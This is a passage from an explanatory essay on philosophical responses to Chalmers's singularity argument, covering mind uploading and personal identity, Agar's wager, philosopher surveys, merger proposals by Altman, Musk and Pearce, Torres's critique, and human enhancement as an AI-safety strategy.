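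That reply seems reasonable. In gradual uploading, each new part works alongside the remaining brain before the next part goes in. In instant uploading, no artificial part ever works with the living brain, even though the two processes look similar when the gradual one takes only seconds. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference matters. Wiley and Koene (2016) argued against preferring the gradual method in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. Clas Weber answered their objection in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* and defended the view that a person could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

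Chalmers's own verdicts depend on the method:

| Method | Chalmers's view |
| --- | --- |
| Gradual uploading | The safest method; he is reasonably confident that the person survives |
| Destructive uploading by scanning | He leans towards survival but is unsure enough to hesitate |
| Nondestructive uploading | Fission is the optimist's best account, but he has no firm view |
| Reviving a frozen brain | Naturally seen as waking from a long coma |
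| Reconstruction from records | No firm view; the answer probably follows from one's view of scanning |

His willingness to upload depends on the gradual method, which he warns may not arrive in his lifetime.

### Jumps in space

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that a person who survived destructive uploading could jump from place to place. A man might be in Australia in his biological body and a moment later in the United States as an upload, without passing through anywhere in between. They thought objects don't behave like that.

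Chalmers answered with the example of Yale University, which moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. He didn't know the exact circumstances, but he imagined that the university changed location the moment an official decree took effect, without passing through the places in between. Databases can move in much the same way. So there is no general rule that objects must move continuously.

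The university example is less helpful on whether people can jump. A university's location depends partly on people agreeing about it, but agreement can't keep a dying person alive. Chalmers said something similar about the ship, warning that questions about ships may be partly about how we use words, while personal survival seems to be a deeper matter.

Corabi and Schneider also objected to gradual uploading, because they expected a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers replied that there is no such moment, because the system is 99% brain and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on, and it works as a whole throughout. This is a good answer, but in 2014 Corabi and Schneider were still pessimistic about both methods, because they thought the same problems arise for each.

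### Is there a fact about survival?

All these arguments depend on there being a fact about whether Dave survives. The psychologist Susan Blackmore doubted this in *She won't be me*. She accepted a view that Chalmers had described in 2010, that nobody really survives from one moment to the next. He had presented this view as pessimistic, but she found it "rather liberating and thrilling". In her view, her present self will soon be gone, and what it does will affect many future selves for better or worse.

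Chalmers has a good deal of sympathy with her view. In his 2012 reply, he said he was rather sceptical that there is any deep fact about survival. If there is none, he was inclined to think that people have no special reason to care about their own future selves, although he found such concern impossible to give up. If people came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

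This makes uploading less frightening, but it also weakens Chalmers's self-interested case for integration. If self-interest about the future has no rational basis, people have no rational self-interested reason to become superintelligences rather than leave the future to others.

### Is it worth the risk?

Agar set the metaphysics aside and asked whether uploading would be a sensible bet. He called his argument "Searle's Wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God.

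| Choice | If uploads are conscious | If they are not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the brain | A long life with modest enhancements | A long life with modest enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | A longer life with far greater abilities | Death |

Agar thought that even a 20% chance that Searle is right would make uploading irrational. He expected medicine to extend life greatly before uploading becomes possible, so people would have a lot to lose. He made an exception for the terminally ill. He also doubted that the extra abilities would be worth much to people choosing in advance. Most people would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are the same, because most of the benefit comes from the first million.

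The wager also applies to gradual uploading, because Agar counted gradual replacement as uploading once electronics became the main basis of a person's mind. He would let people replace only outlying systems, such as those that process vision.

The numbers favour Agar less than they seem to. Suppose death is worth 0 and a long, modestly enhanced biological life is worth 1. With an 80% chance of survival, uploading is the better bet if the uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). Agar therefore has to argue either that the uploaded life would be less than 25% better or that people should be especially unwilling to gamble with their lives. For someone who also saw a 20% chance that the upload would not be the same person, the chance of survival would fall to 64%, and the uploaded life would have to be worth more than about 1.56.

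Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* that people can't follow a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because it would forbid too much. This objection counts against Agar's bolder statements, such as his claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain. It has less force where Agar says that the risk must be more than tiny and that people must weigh it against the rewards.

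A bigger difficulty is Agar's assumption, in his table, that keeping the brain is safe. Elsewhere in the paper, he saw little chance of a stable social compact between biological humans and uploads whose powers kept growing. If he was right, people who refused to upload might not get the long and comfortable life assumed in the wager.

### What philosophers think

Disagreement among informed people is one reason for doubt. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cited, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. Those who held a psychological theory of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%.

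The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a broader group of philosophers and added a question about mind uploading, which they described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. Of the 1,017 who answered, 27.5% chose survival and 54.2% chose death. The question didn't distinguish gradual uploading from scanning, so the results don't directly measure opinion on Chalmers's preferred method. On teletransportation, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death, but the two surveys used different samples and methods, so the difference from 2009 may not reflect a change of opinion.

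Doubts about consciousness probably don't account for all of the pessimism. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and only 27% rejected it, so some philosophers may think an upload would be conscious but someone else. If the survey is a guide to the odds, the chance of surviving an upload is about one in three, counting only those who chose survival or death. By Agar's reasoning, the uploaded life would then have to be worth about three times as much as the biological one.

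### Surviving the enhancement

An upload would still need enhancement to become superintelligent, perhaps until it thought in a completely different way. Chalmers thinks the original person could survive this too, if the changes came one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

His argument is weaker here than in the case of the 100 months. There, every new part does exactly what the old one did, so Dave thinks and behaves as he always has, but enhancement is meant to change how a person thinks. Each step might be small, but the resulting superintelligence might share few of Dave's concerns. Agar suspected that most parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them. An upload that stayed close to Dave's way of thinking would avoid this danger, but would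 be less likely to keep up with the machines.

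## How do transhumanists and AI-risk researchers use the argument?

The first people to answer Chalmers in print said little about whether humans would have to become superintelligent. Their commentaries filled two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. Awret (2012), the guest editor, wrote in *Introduction* that the project began at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, and that the journal both invited commentaries and accepted submissions.

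In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by their attitude to an intelligence explosion. He counted about four that treated it as likely, eleven or so that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were wholly sceptical. These add up to 25 because he didn't classify the article by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was about consciousness. Of the four that treated an explosion as likely, three were by AI researchers and none was by a philosopher. The tally doesn't measure wider opinion, since people who write commentaries on a paper about the singularity already find the subject worth their time.

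Chalmers also sorted the articles by their main subject. About twelve were about whether there would be a singularity, or AI at all. Three were about how to manage a singularity, three about what it would be like, three about consciousness, three about personal identity, and two about links to science fiction and theology. His list does not include the choice between extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. The articles on consciousness and identity are relevant to whether a person could survive integration, not to whether anyone would need it.

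The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the universe must end in a collapse too hot for any carbon-based life, so people would have to upload themselves or leave the future to tougher machines. He agreed with Chalmers that humans must give up their biological bodies, but because of heat and pressure in the remote future rather than competition with faster minds. Awret described Hanson's legal contracts as obliging superintelligent machines to upload humans. People would then bargain for integration in advance, while they still had something to offer.

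Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compared what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience. In Awret's summary, participants might not notice that anything had happened, except that the outside world would seem to slow to a crawl. Observers might miss the explosion altogether, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If so, people who stayed biological would lose track of what the machines were doing. Chalmers expected observers to notice something, if only "a brief period of interaction" or "sudden death".

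### Who cites the passage on integration?

The clearest reuse of the passage is Chalmers's own, in the 2014 excerpt that opens with it. Other authors tend to cite him on other points. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites him on self-improving machines and on whether intelligence brings benevolence. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) cites the excerpt when it raises questions about replacing the nervous system with artificial parts.

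*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) cites Chalmers on the prospect of AI overtaking humans, then recommends adding to the brain, a remedy he thought would be temporary. The additions could be electronic interfaces or implanted organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The paper recommends these over replacing parts of the brain because they are easier to scale up and less affected by the brain's own limits. But organoids have the same slow neurons as the brain, and an interface leaves the original brain in place.

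Many people who say that humans should merge with machines reason like Chalmers without citing him, and the idea is older than his paper. Chalmers had read Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), so the documented influence runs from Moravec to him. In that book, Moravec predicted that machines would supersede humans. According to Blackford's summary, Moravec also offered an alternative in which the machines might be transformed humans, since people would resist being overtaken by their own artificial offspring.

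### Uploading for its own sake

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond the limits of human biology, though not all of them think this requires replacing the brain. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* quotes the *Transhumanist FAQ* of the organisation Humanity+, in which posthumans could be wholly synthetic beings, enhanced uploads, or biological humans with many small improvements. But the paper treats replacing the nervous system as central to the movement's leading versions.

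In *Intelligence Unbound*, the passage about the biological core became part of a wider case for uploading, much of which would apply even if there were no superintelligence to keep pace with. Broderick listed the attractions in his introduction: no more colds or cancer, backup copies in case of accidents, and faster thought. The transhumanist philosopher Max More wanted more life and the chance to explore the stars.

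Kurzweil's version is closer to Chalmers's. He expects people to start with brain implants and move to uploading around the middle of the century. In 2001, nine years before Chalmers's paper, he wrote in response to Stephen Hawking that connecting brains directly to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Chalmers suspects nearly the same thing, that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be a first stage.

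More recently, Kurzweil has described the machines as part of humanity. He told Fortune (*Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026) that people created AI and that it is "a way of us expanding who we are". If so, humans can hardly fall behind, because the machines' achievements count as human ones. This view partly resembles Chalmers's idea of the extended mind. But a phone can be part of someone's mind because its owner relies on it and directs it. A superintelligence that thought without human direction would not extend anyone's mind, even if people had built it.

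### Pearce's biological alternative

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce sets out three futures: humans fuse with machines, machines replace humans, or the two evolve together while minds stay biological. He considers the first two unlikely and expects the third.

Pearce's argument for the third borrows Chalmers's proportionality thesis. As AI improves, it gives people better tools for editing their genes and changing how their cells use them. These tools make people more intelligent, so they can design better tools and become more intelligent again. If the thesis is true, the loop should work for brains as well as for software. Pearce calls the result an "organic Singularity".

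This is a fair use of the thesis, and Chalmers acknowledged that enhanced people might start an intelligence explosion. But the thesis covers only how much each generation gains, not how long a generation takes. A company can train a new model in months, while a person born with edited genes needs about twenty years to grow up. Even if the tools worked on adults, their brains would still run at the speed of neurons. Pearce concedes that self-enhancement looks too slow to compete with software.

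Pearce needs another reason to think that software won't outpace humans, and he finds one in consciousness. A person sees a moving red ball as one object, although different neurons process its colour, shape and motion. Pearce doubts that separate cells signalling to one another could produce this unity. He conjectures that the brain produces it with quantum states that last less than a millionth of a billionth of a second and that digital computers can't reproduce. If so, uploading would be impossible, and a computer could never understand experience, which he thinks a real superintelligence must do.

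He describes the conjecture as little more than "philosophical hand-waving" until someone can test it with instruments that don't yet exist. If it is right, it would rule out Chalmers's favoured solution, but his main worry would remain, because an unconscious machine that outperformed people at science, business and war would leave them just as far behind.

### Merging as a business plan

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a stark version of "integrate or be left behind" in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) A year earlier, he had told *The New Yorker* that the extreme form of the merge would be uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would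 love that.

Altman's claim is stronger than Chalmers's. He offered two outcomes instead of four, and he was writing about whether humans will survive, while Chalmers was writing about matching the machines' speed and capacity. Altman also used "merge" more loosely, suggesting that it might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, which would not make them superintelligent.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, described the problem as one of bandwidth. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he suggested that a fast connection between brain and computer could create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, which might help people control AI and remain useful. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and the paralysed patient used it to move a cursor on a screen. Kurzweil advises another brain-interface company, Subsense.

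Implants like these restore abilities that most people already have. Much better ones might let a person send instructions to a computer as fast as they could think of them. But even a perfect connection between brain and computer would not affect Chalmers's argument, because he sees the brain itself as the bottleneck, whereas Musk sees the connection as the bottleneck.

### Torres's case against the merge

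The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the whole programme in July 2026 in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Torres (2026) started from Altman's May post, which said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres found this hard to reconcile with "The Merge", and with Altman having signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

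One of Torres's objections is about power, because an uploaded mind has to run on a computer that somebody will own. Torres thinks the technology's backers would never let most people join them, and cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's argument that billionaires want to upload to escape a world they are destroying. Torres also argues that uploads could share memories and personality traits so easily that individuals would merge into a hive mind, and that they would be so unlike people that they would count as a new species.

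In 2014, Broderick had answered an older complaint of this kind, that uploading appeals to lonely programmers who hate their bodies. He said that some supporters simply want more of life, though he admitted that many do dislike the body's limitations. More offered himself as a counterexample, since he went to the gym five days a week and, by 2013, could leg-press 720 pounds fifteen times. This is a reasonable defence of people's motives, but it doesn't address ownership, which is the best part of Torres's case. Whoever runs the data centre could pause, copy or delete an upload, but can't do that to a person with a living brain.

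Torres is less convincing on the hive mind. He infers what all uploads would do from what they could do, but someone who valued their privacy could decline to share their memories. He is also more confident that ordinary people would be shut out than the evidence allows, since nobody knows what uploading would cost.

If Torres is right about access, though, Chalmers's argument becomes more worrying, because most people would be inferior both to the machines and to a small group of superintelligent former humans. Broderick, who favours uploading, similarly expected humanity to split into biological and uploaded species, and warned that competition is fiercest between close relatives. His warning is a reason to doubt that uploads would look after biological humans merely because they had once been human.

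### Human-based AI first

Enhancement and uploading appeal to people worried about the dangers of AI because they might produce a superintelligence with human values. Chalmers's first maxim for managing an intelligence explosion was to build "human-based AI first (if possible)", meaning enhanced people or emulations of people. He expected such systems to keep the basic values of the humans they came from, which are imperfect in ways that people at least understand.

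This advice matters only if intelligence doesn't produce good values by itself. Chalmers contrasted David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything, with Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion", and humans would have little to fear from machines of any origin. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* cites this discussion and points out that the usual argument from superintelligence to catastrophe depends on Kant being wrong.

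The safety argument also avoids most of the philosophical problems with uploading, because it requires only that uploads act on human values. They don't have to be conscious or be the same people as the originals, as they would for someone who uploads to keep up with the machines. An emulated research team could still do useful work on making other systems safe even if it was unconscious or consisted of copies of people who had died.

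But non-human AI came first. Chalmers had said in 2010 that this was entirely possible and that trying to stop other kinds of research was probably unrealistic. His estimates also made it likely. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he expected a full simulation of a human to take much longer. In 2012, he predicted that scientists would simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of the century. He allowed another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more after that for the body and its surroundings, and called this a conservative guess.

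### How far off is emulation?

In 2013, a Japanese supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate what Broderick described as 1% of one second of human brain activity. A computer would therefore need to be about 250,000 times more powerful to keep up with a whole brain. That is 18 doublings, which would take 27 years at the 18 months per doubling he assumed. He estimated that it would take perhaps 30 years, until the early 2040s.

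Computing power is only part of the problem, because that simulation didn't copy anyone's brain. An emulation needs a map of a particular brain, and the only complete maps so far are of very small animals. Researchers finished the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in the 1980s. In 2024 an international team published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simplified computer model based on the fly's map reproduced some of the circuits that control feeding and grooming.

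A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody has mapped one in that detail. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, including how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning, both of which a person's memories presumably depend on.

### Would uploads have kept their lead?

Even if emulation had come first, the advantage might not have lasted. Yudkowsky used flight as an analogy for the two routes, arguing that it is easier to work out aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. Moravec thought that uploads would lose to minds designed for computers unless the uploads became radically non-human. If he was right, uploads that kept human values might be unable to keep up with the machines.

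Competition among uploads might change their values as well. Hanson expected employers to make many copies of the best workers, if those workers agreed. Over time, most uploads would descend from people who didn't mind being copied, or even deleted so long as another copy survived. This would happen even if nobody enhanced or reprogrammed them. Chalmers's claim that human-based systems would probably share human values is plausible for the first generation of uploads, but much less so after many generations.

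Uploads might still have given people more time to work on AI safety, because a trustworthy team of uploads running a hundred times faster than normal could do a century's thinking in a year. The same speed would give the team enormous power over everyone else, so the plan would depend on choosing the right people.

### Smarter humans as a safety strategy

With emulation so far behind, some AI-risk writers now hope that more intelligent biological humans will help. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) argued that human intelligence amplification would reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity. The argument uses Nick Bostrom's "reversal test", which asks people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. Tsvibt reasoned that making people less intelligent would not make the world safer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if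 the present level of intelligence were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help.

The first step is open to doubt. Less capable AI researchers would build dangerous systems more slowly, which might give society longer to prepare, but they would also be worse at making those systems safe. The net effect could go either way, and the same is true of making researchers more capable. Much depends on what the enhanced people choose to work on, which the reversal test can't settle. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the follow-up to the first post, set out to list every reason why amplification might increase the risk.

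*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more specifically that the alignment problem is probably solvable, but not by present researchers. The problem is to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and present researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. People a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to. They would also be "pre-aligned", because they would have roughly the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

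That last point is Chalmers's reason for preferring human-based AI, though the page doesn't credit him with it. The proposal is much more modest than his, so it avoids some of his difficulties. Nobody would need to become a superintelligence, so enhancement would be less likely to change people's values beyond recognition or to end the original person's life, as Schneider warned in Fortune that radical enhancement might. The page accepts that people could reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced group. It recommends starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work inside a well-designed institution.

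Time is a bigger obstacle. The enhanced researchers might need decades, and according to the page they could not win a race against AI companies, so governments would have to shut down frontier AI development first. That is far more than *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. Without a shutdown, the plan would probably fail for the same reason as human-based AI, which is that AI not based on humans would be developed first.

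With a shutdown, the plan to enhance researchers could succeed without leading to integration. The researchers would keep their biological brains and build a superintelligence that treated people well. Everyone else would live as the machines' inferiors, safely and perhaps very happily. Chalmers thought this much less attractive than becoming the machines' peers.
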